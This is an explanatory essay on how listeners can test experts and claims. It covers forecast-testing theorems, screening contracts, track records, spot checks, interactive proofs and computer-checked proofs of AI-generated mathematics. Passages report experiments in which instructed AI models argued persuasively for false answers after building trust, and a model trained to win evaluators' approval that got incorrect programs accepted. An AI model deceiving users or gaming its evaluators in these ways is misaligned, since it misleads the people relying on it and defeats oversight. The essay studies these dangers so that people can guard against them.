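Someone who forecasts the next day's weather each evening reveals only a small part of what he believes. A full theory would give the chance of rain on Wednesday both if Tuesday is dry and if Tuesday is wet. Over 30 days, the forecaster states 30 probabilities, while a full theory contains more than a billion, one for each possible sequence of wet and dry days before each forecast.

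The game theorist Shmaya proved that essentially every fair test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes can be manipulated, even with endless data. But in 2006 Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed that a tester can avoid manipulation by examining the speaker's full theory. Their test assigns each theory a set of infinite sequences of outcomes. The theory gives that set a probability of 1, and nearly all other theories give it a probability of 0. The speaker passes only if the actual sequence belongs to his theory's set.

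Nobody can observe an infinite sequence. Foster and Vohra describe a later test that rejects an uninformed expert after a finite time, but that time can be extremely long. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that no fair test can guarantee rejection by a fixed date. Before he starts, the uninformed expert can pick a huge number and a strategy that will probably keep him from being rejected until the listener has collected that many observations.

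### Comparing several experts

A listener who has predictions from several speakers can compare their scores instead of setting a pass mark. A scoring rule penalises a speaker more heavily the less probability he gave to what happened. One speaker's score is hard to interpret on its own, because even someone who knows everything about a fair coin will score badly at predicting its tosses. If two speakers predict the same events, they face the same difficulty, so the difference between their scores can help the listener judge which of them predicts better.

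In 2008, Feinberg and Stewart proposed a related test called cross-calibration, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. In the place where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on his own. But it always rains when his rival says 100% and never when his rival says 0%, so his 50% was wrong for both groups of days. According to Foster and Vohra, this test is fair to true experts, and an uninformed expert can't be sure of passing it.

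An uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing a test that compares him with a rival, because he doesn't know what the rival will predict. If he knew the rival's method and the rule for comparing them, the rival would just be part of a known test, and Sandroni's theorem would apply. A far more capable speaker might be able to predict a weaker rival's forecasts well enough to exploit this.

The comparison also depends on having a true expert in the group. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that forecaster within a fixed time. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all produce false forecasts that pass whatever the data, even without coordinating. So a listener can't use comparison to check whether a group includes an expert,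 only to identify one who is there.

### Tests that are too hard to cheat

Sandroni's theorem shows that the uninformed expert has a good strategy, but not that he can work it out. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this gap to design a test that depends on factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to a given number. Checking that 101 × 103 = 10,403 is easier than starting with 10,403 and finding 101 and 103. Nobody knows a way to factor numbers hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

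The tester reads a sequence of zeros and ones as a large number followed by its factors. She fails any forecaster who didn't give the correct factors a high probability before they appeared. A true expert can predict the factors because he knows the process that generates the sequence, while an uninformed expert sees only the large number and has to factor it himself.

Foster and Vohra conclude that a listener should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Testing predictions protects a listener well against speakers with limited computing power, but a far more capable speaker might manage the calculation needed to pass without knowing anything about the process being predicted.

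### Charging for mistakes

In the theory so far, a true expert already knows the probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) considers experts who don't know them yet but can find out more, and charlatans who can't. The listener offers a contract in which the speaker receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. The listener hopes that only experts will accept.

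Suppose everyone knows that a treatment's chance of success is either 75% or 25%, and the speaker considers the two equally likely. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right figure 75% of the time. Whitmeyer and Zhang use these probabilities in an example. To show how a contract could work, suppose also that the payment is £370, the penalty is £800 and the study costs £40.

| | Charlatan | Expert who runs the study |
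|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying the penalty | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Average penalty | £400 | £300 |
| Cost of the study | none | £40 |
| Average result after the £370 payment | loses £30 | gains £30 |

The charlatan refuses the contract and the expert accepts it, although they started with the same beliefs. If the expert couldn't learn anything, then for any contract that every expert would accept, every charlatan would accept it too.

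But the contract in the table deters only a charlatan who knows that he is guessing. Suppose another charlatan is 90% sure, for no good reason, that the treatment's chance of success is 75%. He thinks it has only a 30% chance of failing, so he names failure, expects to gain £130 on average, and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can solve this problem, because if every expert would accept a contract, some charlatans with the right beliefs would too. A charlatan who believes his own claims is therefore much harder to deter than one who knows he is guessing.

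The listener also needs to know roughly what the expert's research costs and how much it improves the forecast. Otherwise he can't choose a payment and a penalty that attract experts but not charlatans.

### Predictions that cannot fail, and truths that come too early

Many speakers avoid all these tests by never making a definite prediction. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus of Lydia that if he attacked the Persians, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. The prophecy would have come true whichever side lost, so its success was no evidence that the oracle could see the future.

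A forecast without a date has a similar defect. Someone who predicts a financial crisis may turn out to be right, but nobody can show that he was wrong, because he can always ask for more time. A listener can guard against this by getting the speaker to agree beforehand on a date and on what would count as failure. A refusal suggests that the speaker is unwilling to risk being proved wrong, though honest experts sometimes can't be precise either.

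Advice about decisions is harder to test, because people see only the results of the choice they made. If things go badly, the adviser can say that the alternative would have been worse. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an outsider can tell which of two rivals is better informed when, for example, a government acts and an opposition recommends something else. A scoring rule can eventually identify the better-informed side if both commit at the same time, but no scoring rule works in general if one side can respond to the other's choice, as oppositions usually do.

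Even a rule that works loses much of the benefit of good decisions, because it rewards the government for looking well informed instead of for choosing well. Babichenko proves that when there are two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, the share the public could get by letting the government toss a coin.

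Some true claims lead to predictions that no one can check for a long time. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the earth goes round the sun. If he was right, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. Tycho Brahe, the best astronomical observer of the sixteenth century, found no such shift and counted this against the theory. The stars were so far away that the shift was too small for him to see, and Friedrich Bessel didn't measure it until 1838. A listener in 1600 who insisted on this test would have rejected a true theory.

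The listener could instead ask when the speaker will be ready for a test. Al-Najjar, Weinstein and two colleagues designed a test in which the speaker names a date by which he will have learned enough to make sharp predictions. As Foster and Vohra report, true experts pass and uninformed ones can't, provided that people can learn about the process being predicted from data and will eventually have little left to learn. Copernicus could hardly have named a date for the shift in the stars, because measuring it required telescopes that nobody had invented yet.

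## Waiting for data and trusting a record of past accuracy

A listener who can't judge a claim today may be able to judge it later, once an experiment has finished or other people have tried the idea. But waiting can be dangerous. Louis XV avoided taking a side on inoculation and later died of smallpox. A speaker's track record can shorten the wait, because other people have already seen how the speaker's earlier claims turned out.

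### What waiting is worth

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true. Acting on it gains 100 if it is true and loses 60 if it is false. Acting now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 on average, so he would do better to ignore the claim. If he waits for a decisive result, he will act only if the claim proves true, so he never loses the 60. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 90 = 27 on average if the delay reduces the gain by a tenth, but only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 if it reduces the gain by 95%.

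The best choice also depends on how likely the claim is.

| Chance that the claim is true | Act now | Wait, losing a tenth of the gain | Wait, losing 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 36 | 54 | 3 |
| 90% | 84 | 81 | 4.5 |

With these gains and losses, a listener who would lose 10% of the gain by waiting should act at once only if the claim is at least 86% likely to be true. If he would lose 95% of the gain, the threshold falls to 39%.

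Few results are decisive. Suppose the listener gives up a tenth of the gain to wait for a test that comes out positive for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Waiting is then worth about 20, compared with 27 for a decisive test. If the test comes out positive for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, waiting is worth nothing, because acting would lose money on average even after a positive result. Waiting also makes less sense when mistakes cost little. If acting on a false claim cost 1 instead of 60, acting now would be worth 29.3, more than the 27 from waiting for a decisive test.

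A listener who knows little about the subject may have to ask the speaker what would be lost by waiting. A dishonest speaker can then easily avoid a check by saying that the opportunity is about to disappear. The listener needs evidence of urgency that doesn't come from the speaker.

### Semmelweis and Wegener

In the 1840s, Vienna's main hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in one and midwives in the other. According to The New York Review of Books, 1,989 (9.9%) of the 20,042 women admitted to the students' clinic between 1841 and 1846 died. In the midwives' clinic, 691 (3.9%) of 17,791 died. (The magazine prints 3.3%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, caused most of these deaths.

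Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the students' clinic, suspected that students were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. In May 1847 he began requiring everyone to wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients. In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated the death rates from his records. The rate in the students' clinic was 11.3% from July 1840 to October 1846, and 2.0% from June 1847 to February 1849.

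The doctors who doubted Semmelweis in late 1847 had much less evidence than these figures provide. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, explain that the first published results covered only seven months of washing, with a death rate of 3.04%. The rate for the previous five months appeared to be 5.6%, but it was probably 7.8%, because someone seems to have recorded 912 births in February instead of 312. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, attributed the difference to natural variation, and Professor Levy in Copenhagen also thought it was chance. This was plausible, since the monthly rate had ranged from under 1% to over 22% in 1841 alone.

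The rate had also fallen to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before anyone was washing in chlorine. Semmelweis attributed this to the doctor who had temporarily replaced him, who rarely attended autopsies and whose students rarely did either. The rate jumped to 18.3% in April 1847, after Semmelweis returned, but a critic could have seen both changes as more of the same variation. According to Lynøe and colleagues, the much lower rate for 1848, 1.27%, was not published until 1861. Some people were convinced sooner. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice from January 1852, described his evidence as "overwhelming testimony".

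The doubters were also partly right about the theory. Semmelweis first blamed only matter from corpses. In the autumn of 1847, doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then other patients, many of whom died. He had to extend his theory to include decaying matter from living people.

But doctors didn't have to believe the theory to wash their hands. The students' clinic took in about 265 women a month. If washing brought its death rate down to that of the midwives' clinic, it would save about 16 lives a month. Using only what was known in 1847, a doctor who gave the idea only a 10% chance of working should have expected each month of delay to lead to 1.6 avoidable deaths on average, and washing to take only some time and trouble.

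Semmelweis's successor, Carl Braun, kept the two questions apart in this way. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, report that Braun listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th. He fiercely opposed the idea that it was the only cause, but he seems to have kept the handwashing. He also wanted to bar any student who had touched a corpse from examining women that day. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, the clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's rate, but at the 1846 rate it would have had 2,208 more.

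Lynøe and colleagues view the successors less favourably, saying that the clinic continued the washing only half-heartedly and that the death rate reached 9.1% in 1854. Jadraque and Carter's count stops in 1853, so both accounts may be right. People who follow a practice without accepting the reason for it may become careless about it sooner.

Waiting did much less harm in the case of continental drift. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that similar fossils and rocks occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists didn't accept that continents move until the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor had revealed new crust forming at underwater ridges and spreading outwards.

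The geologists had good reasons to doubt Wegener. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent, and he thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. Nobody's life depended on the answer, so they could suspend judgement. But waiting might never have settled the question if nobody had surveyed the ocean floor.

### From a track record to trust

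Suppose 1,000 people offer to answer yes-or-no questions about the future. Ten are experts who are right 90% of the time, and the other 990 are guessing. After five questions, about 6 experts and 31 guessers will have perfect records, so someone with a perfect record has only a 16% chance of being an expert. After ten questions, only three or four experts and one guesser will still have perfect records, and the chance rises to 78%. A long record can therefore give a listener good reason to trust a speaker's next answer without waiting to see whether it is right. (Probability forecasts are harder to use this way, because an uninformed expert can manipulate many tests of them.)

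This reasoning assumes that the listener can find out how the speaker's past claims turned out. Huang points out in *Track Records* that laypeople usually see only a fraction of what an expert has believed, and often can't tell whether those beliefs were right. The visible part may also be unrepresentative. A top scientist who works only on extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a mediocre one who doesn't.

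The outcomes also have to be independent of the predictions. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) describes a model by Rudiger and Vigier in which a financial expert with little ability recommends a share. Her followers buy it, which raises the price and makes her appear to have been right.

Trusting a record also assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. An investor might take a company's success with electric cars as evidence that it will succeed with electric helicopters, but a successful helicopter would be stronger evidence. The problem is worst when the speaker is more capable than every expert, because the record can cover only questions that others have settled.

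The listener also has to assume that the speaker isn't building up trust to exploit it in one deception. Suppose a borrower repays £10 on twenty occasions and then asks for £10,000. The repayments are good evidence that he isn't careless or broke. But a patient swindler would have repaid the small loans just as an honest man would, so the repayments don't help the lender tell the two apart (the likelihood ratio is 1). A good record is safer to rely on if the speaker, like a shopkeeper in a small town, has more to gain from being trusted in future than from a single betrayal.

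### How a false expert can keep a good reputation

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead a listener about why the speaker has been right. In Silva's model, clients visit an expert one at a time, and each must choose between two options. A true expert has some knowledge of her own about which option is right, while a false expert has only what she remembers her earlier clients telling her. Everyone can see how often the expert's past clients chose correctly after consulting her.

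In Silva's main example, each client has a clue that is useless without the previous client's clue, so on his own he would choose correctly half the time. The false expert has heard both clues, and by combining them she can give the right advice 75% of the time on average. If a true expert is also right 75% of the time, the public can't tell a true expert from a false one by her successes and failures, however many they see.

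The false expert has a reason to hide her method. Some clients have clues that would be of little use even when combined with the previous client's. If they knew how she worked, they wouldn't bother to visit, and she would have nothing to combine with the next client's clue. Eventually nobody would come. But if clients think she may have a special gift, they all keep coming, and she stays well informed. Silva took the idea from oracles such as the one at Delphi. Some historians think the priests there gave good advice because influential visitors kept them informed.

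For Silva's result to hold, a true expert who could be right more than 75% of the time must sometimes give bad advice on purpose, so that her record matches the false expert's. In the model, she has no reason to do better because every client comes anyway. A true expert competing with a rival probably would do better, and the public could then distinguish her from the false expert.

The false expert in this model gives her clients better answers than they would have found alone. Trusting her supposed gift would mislead them only on a question that no earlier client had told her anything useful about.

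### When everyone follows the best record

Philosophers often treat track records as the best evidence of expertise and assume that the main difficulty is obtaining them. Huang used a computer simulation to test what happens when everyone can see everyone else's full and accurate record.

In the simulation, a group of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In each round, every scientist does the following:

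1. She predicts her next toss and then makes it. She gets a higher score the closer her prediction was to the result. For example, if she gave heads a 30% chance, she scores 0.51 for heads and 0.91 for tails. Her average score so far is her track record, which everyone can see.
2. She revises her beliefs in the light of the toss, with some random error. Some scientists make larger errors than others.
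3. She picks the scientists with the best records as her informants. The most selective scientists listen to the top 5%, and the least selective to the top half.
4. She combines her own conclusion with the average opinion of her informants. Scientists differ in how much weight they give to each.

Huang compared this group with one whose members ranked each other by track record but relied only on their own tosses. She averaged the results over 600 runs of 100 rounds. The scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average than those who worked alone. The connection between being widely trusted and being accurate was also much weaker among the scientists who listened.

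Early records depend heavily on luck. Scientists who happen to predict the first few tosses well gain followers, and their errors spread through the group. Longer records don't correct these errors, because by then everyone believes nearly the same thing. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 70% will score only 0.0004 more per toss, on average, than one who says 72%. It would take thousands of tosses to tell the two apart reliably.

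Huang then tried two changes. When the scientists ignored each other until the 51st round, their accuracy rose greatly once they began to listen. When half of them chose their informants at random, accuracy improved by less, since some were now listening to people who were usually wrong. Neither change is easy in practice. Research is often too slow and expensive for anyone to wait for long records. Although a group may benefit if some members listen to people with poor records, each member does better by listening to the people with the best records.

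The simulated scientists are also more naive than real ones need to be, because they trust the best record after three tosses as much as the best record after a hundred. A sensible listener would give little weight to a short record. Huang discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which trust builds up slowly and the group does learn to rely on its most reliable members. Track records are therefore most useful when they are long and the speakers formed their opinions before they began to follow one another.

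### Do people learn from an AI system's record?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on whether people use an adviser's record at all. Participants first answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They got about half right on average. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

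The adviser was usually an AI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Depending on the participant's group, the adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

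| Experiment | Participants told the correct answer after each question? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participants unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participants sure of a correct answer | Yes | 67% | not used | 21% |
| 3: AI, participants sure of a correct answer | No | 38% | not used | 48% |
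| 4: AI, participants sure of their answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | not used |
| 4: Human, participants sure of their answer | Yes | 51% | 45% | not used |

When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they trusted the AI less if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong AI persuaded 48% of participants and the always-right one 38%, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the AI that had been wrong.

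In the third experiment, learning from the AI's record made participants easier to deceive. After being right four times in a row, the AI argued for a false answer, and 67% of participants gave up the correct one, even though they had been about 95% sure of it.

In the same experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. Those who received feedback accepted the false answer 25% of the time after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Feedback on plain hints was therefore enough for people to learn from the AI's record, but they accepted false answers more often when the AI could argue for those answers.

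People trusted the AI before it had any record of accuracy. On the first question of the fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. Over all the questions, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A record of being right also helped the AI much more than it helped the humans.

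The human advisers, though, were other participants rather than experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that bad explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

True claims also had only a limited advantage in the experiments. On the fifth question of the first experiment, the AI persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

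Jones and colleagues then combined the experiments, using only conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't explain the difference. Among participants who were 50% confident in their answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among those who were 90% confident, it persuaded them about 77% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. Even for confident people, then, being persuaded was only weak evidence that the AI was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

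The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and nobody received a reward for correct answers. The fourth used a broader group of adults recruited online, but all of them got feedback, so the finding about people without feedback comes entirely from the students. Four answers are also a short record, and someone who uses an AI system at work for months may learn more about its weak points, at least in tasks where mistakes are discovered. But these participants got immediate and certainly correct feedback, which people who ask an AI for career or medical advice rarely get.

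The students without feedback did notice some of the AI's errors. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the AI, they went with its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims didn't become more suspicious of it. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

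Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, the always-wrong AI had been instructed to mislead people. Participants who used it rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9.

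## Checking parts of a claim without understanding the whole

In January 1913 G. H. Hardy, one of England's leading mathematicians, received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the port of Madras. Ramanujan had no degree and no track record that Hardy could look up. He enclosed about 120 mathematical results, nearly all without proof. He had already approached two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, without success. Hardy glanced at the first page and decided that the man must be a fraud. But he kept thinking about the formulas, according to an account on the website of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai. After dinner he took them to his collaborator J. E. Littlewood, and before midnight they had decided that Ramanujan was a genius.

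In a lecture published in 1937, Hardy went through fifteen of the formulas. He recognised a few, including one that Laplace had found a century earlier. Two were integrals, his speciality, and he proved them, though with more trouble than he had expected. Three were continued fractions (fractions whose denominators contain further fractions, without end), and IMSc quotes him as saying that these "defeated me completely". The last two turned out to be wrong or misleading.

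Hardy used the formulas he could judge to assess the ones he couldn't. He thought the continued fractions had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also doubted that Ramanujan was a thief or a hoaxer, because he thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds of such skill. He judged that nonsense would almost never look like this, which implies a very high likelihood ratio in favor of real insight. That was reasonable in 1913, when only an excellent mathematician could have produced a convincing fake.

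Ramanujan had suggested a check of this kind himself. In February 1913 he asked Hardy to verify his results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that there might be some truth in the method behind them. He was slower to explain the method. In a letter that April (Ramanujan, 1913, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*), he denied being afraid that anyone would use it and said he had held back because it was new.

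Anyone can now test Ramanujan's formulas numerically on a computer, and Wolfram reports in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that essentially all of them are correct. But Ramanujan also told Hardy that he could calculate the number of primes below any number with hardly any error. He was wrong, because the subject depends on a branch of mathematics he had never learned. Someone who had confirmed his integrals and then trusted him about primes would have made a mistake.

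### When spot checks generalise

Suppose a speaker sends 120 claims, and a listener picks 30 at random and finds them all true. If 12 of the 120 were false, all 30 would be true only about 3% of the time, so the listener can be fairly confident that the speaker is usually right. But if just one of the 120 were false, the listener would miss it 75% of the time. Random checks are therefore good enough for deciding whether to take a stranger seriously, as Hardy had to, but much less useful to someone whose life depends on a particular claim.

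Hardy tested the claims he was able to test, not a random sample, so his checks support the unchecked claims only if whatever made the checked ones true also produced the others. Ramanujan's feeling for series and continued fractions was behind most of the claims in his letter, but it didn't extend to primes. A listener who can't follow the unchecked claims may not see where the subject changes.

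Spot checks don't work if the speaker can guess what the listener will check and prepares only that. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On ordinary roads, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments on board, a test the software wasn't written to detect.

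A listener can choose claims to check at random, after the speaker has committed to all of them. This works when the listener could check any of the claims, as an inspector could examine any car. It helps much less when the listener can check only a few, since a more capable speaker will know which ones they are.

### How a weak verifier can test a far stronger prover

The structure of some claims lets a listener detect an error without finding where it occurred. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed this for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check someone else's answer, the listener makes a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies the second table by the list, and then multiplies the first table by the result. The listener also multiplies the claimed answer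 by the original list and compares the two results. This takes about three million multiplications. If any number in the claimed answer is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, and 20 repetitions with new random lists reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million.

In the 1980s computer scientists extended this idea to conversations between a weak verifier and a prover with unlimited computing power. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found the best-known example, which concerns graphs, meaning sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by presenting the right relabelling. Showing that they are not isomorphic seems to require ruling out every relabelling, and a graph with 30 points has more than 10³² of them.

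The verifier can test the claim that two graphs are *not* isomorphic as follows:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the prover the scrambled graph.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new coin toss and a new scrambling each time.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the scrambled one matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover has to guess, however intelligent he is. A false claim survives all 20 rounds with a probability of 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Passing is therefore more than a million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is enough to raise a 1% chance that the claim is true to about 99.99%.

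The verifier only needs to toss coins and relabel points, but she has to keep the coin tosses secret, because a prover who saw them could pass with a false claim. If they stay secret, a speaker's greater ability doesn't help him pass with a false claim. In many tests of forecasts, by contrast, an uninformed expert can pass by choosing his answers cleverly.

The same trick works outside mathematics. The statistician Ronald Fisher described a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Someone who can't taste any difference can still test her with eight cups, four of each kind, in a random order. If she were guessing, she would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. If she succeeds, the tester has good reason to think she can taste a difference, though he still won't know what it tastes like.

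In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved how much such conversations can establish. His theorem is IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions on which an all-powerful prover can convince a verifier who has limited time and tosses coins, with a negligible risk of convincing her of something false. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. In both cases, "limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One question in this set is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Othello, on a board of any size. Trying every continuation to find out could take longer than the age of the universe.

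The main tool is a way to check an enormous sum without adding it up. As a tiny example, suppose the prover and the verifier both know the formula f(x, y) = x + y + xy, and the prover claims that its values add up to 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the correct sum is 5.

The verifier asks the prover for a formula that gives, for any x, the total over both values of y. The true formula is 3x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1. Those add up to 5, not the 6 he claimed, so he has to send a false formula such as 4x + 1, which gives 1 and 5. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 41, but f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) is 10 + 21 = 31. The two formulas agree only when x is 0, so any x except 0 would have exposed him.

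With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, too many for the verifier to add up. But she can remove one variable in each round. A prover who started with a false total almost always has to defend another false total in the next round. After the last round, only a single value of the formula is left, and the verifier can calculate it herself.

Shamir's theorem covers questions whose answers follow from exact rules that both sides know. Most claims people need to judge don't follow from such rules. Whether cowpox protects against smallpox depends on what happens in people's bodies, and no conversation can replace looking at patients. Nobody has exact rules for deciding whether a policy is wise. The theorem also assumes the prover has unlimited computing power, while a real speaker may know the right answer without being able to answer all the verifier's random questions. Some researchers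 hope to cover more kinds of questions by adding a rival speaker, which turns the conversation into a debate.

### Is checking easier than finding?

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. This suggests that listeners should be able to check answers they could never have found. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are easy to check NP problems. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

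In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth argues that people generalize too far from such examples. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is no evidence about other problems. He gives an example where checking a solution is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

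The listener can, however, ask for a proof that each program stops and reject any program that comes without one. Whoever wrote the simple program can easily supply a proof. So even if checking is harder in general, a listener may be able to consider only cases where it is easy, and a capable speaker can do the extra work to make an answer checkable.

This reply has merit, but the restriction has drawbacks. Some programs do stop even though any proof that they stop would be too long for anyone to read. A listener who demanded a proof of everything would also have rejected Ramanujan's letter. And a proof establishes only what it states. A buyer who wants software that keeps patients' records safe gains little from a proof that the software eventually stops, and may not be able to define "safe" precisely enough for anyone to prove that the software is safe.

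People also check less well than they could. Testing a program is usually easier than writing it, yet the students who tested programs for Wen and colleagues approved nearly half of the incorrect ones after the model had been trained to win evaluators' approval.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians make a claim checkable by writing a full proof, in which small steps follow from one another. Human referees get tired and skip steps. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write out a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a student or a machine that no one understands, so a more capable author gains no advantage. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean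 in 2013, recalls that nobody imagined then that it would be useful for dealing with AI.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of the model, working together for 88 hours, found a proof that it can. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. De Moura says that members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed.

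The result shows that people can check a proof and still understand little of it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans".

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three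 manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others. A wrong sign had ruined an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two used. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought that only seven were relevant, and found just one with a formal proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. The verified results offer little reassurance about the others, because they aren't a random sample. A false statement can't have a valid Lean proof, so any false results must be among the unverified ones. If 5% of all the main results were false, for example, about 9% of the unverified ones would be. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the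 problems that its model failed to solve, which would help people judge how much to expect from it.

The most extreme case so far came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the primes are distributed, the subject on which Ramanujan went wrong. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

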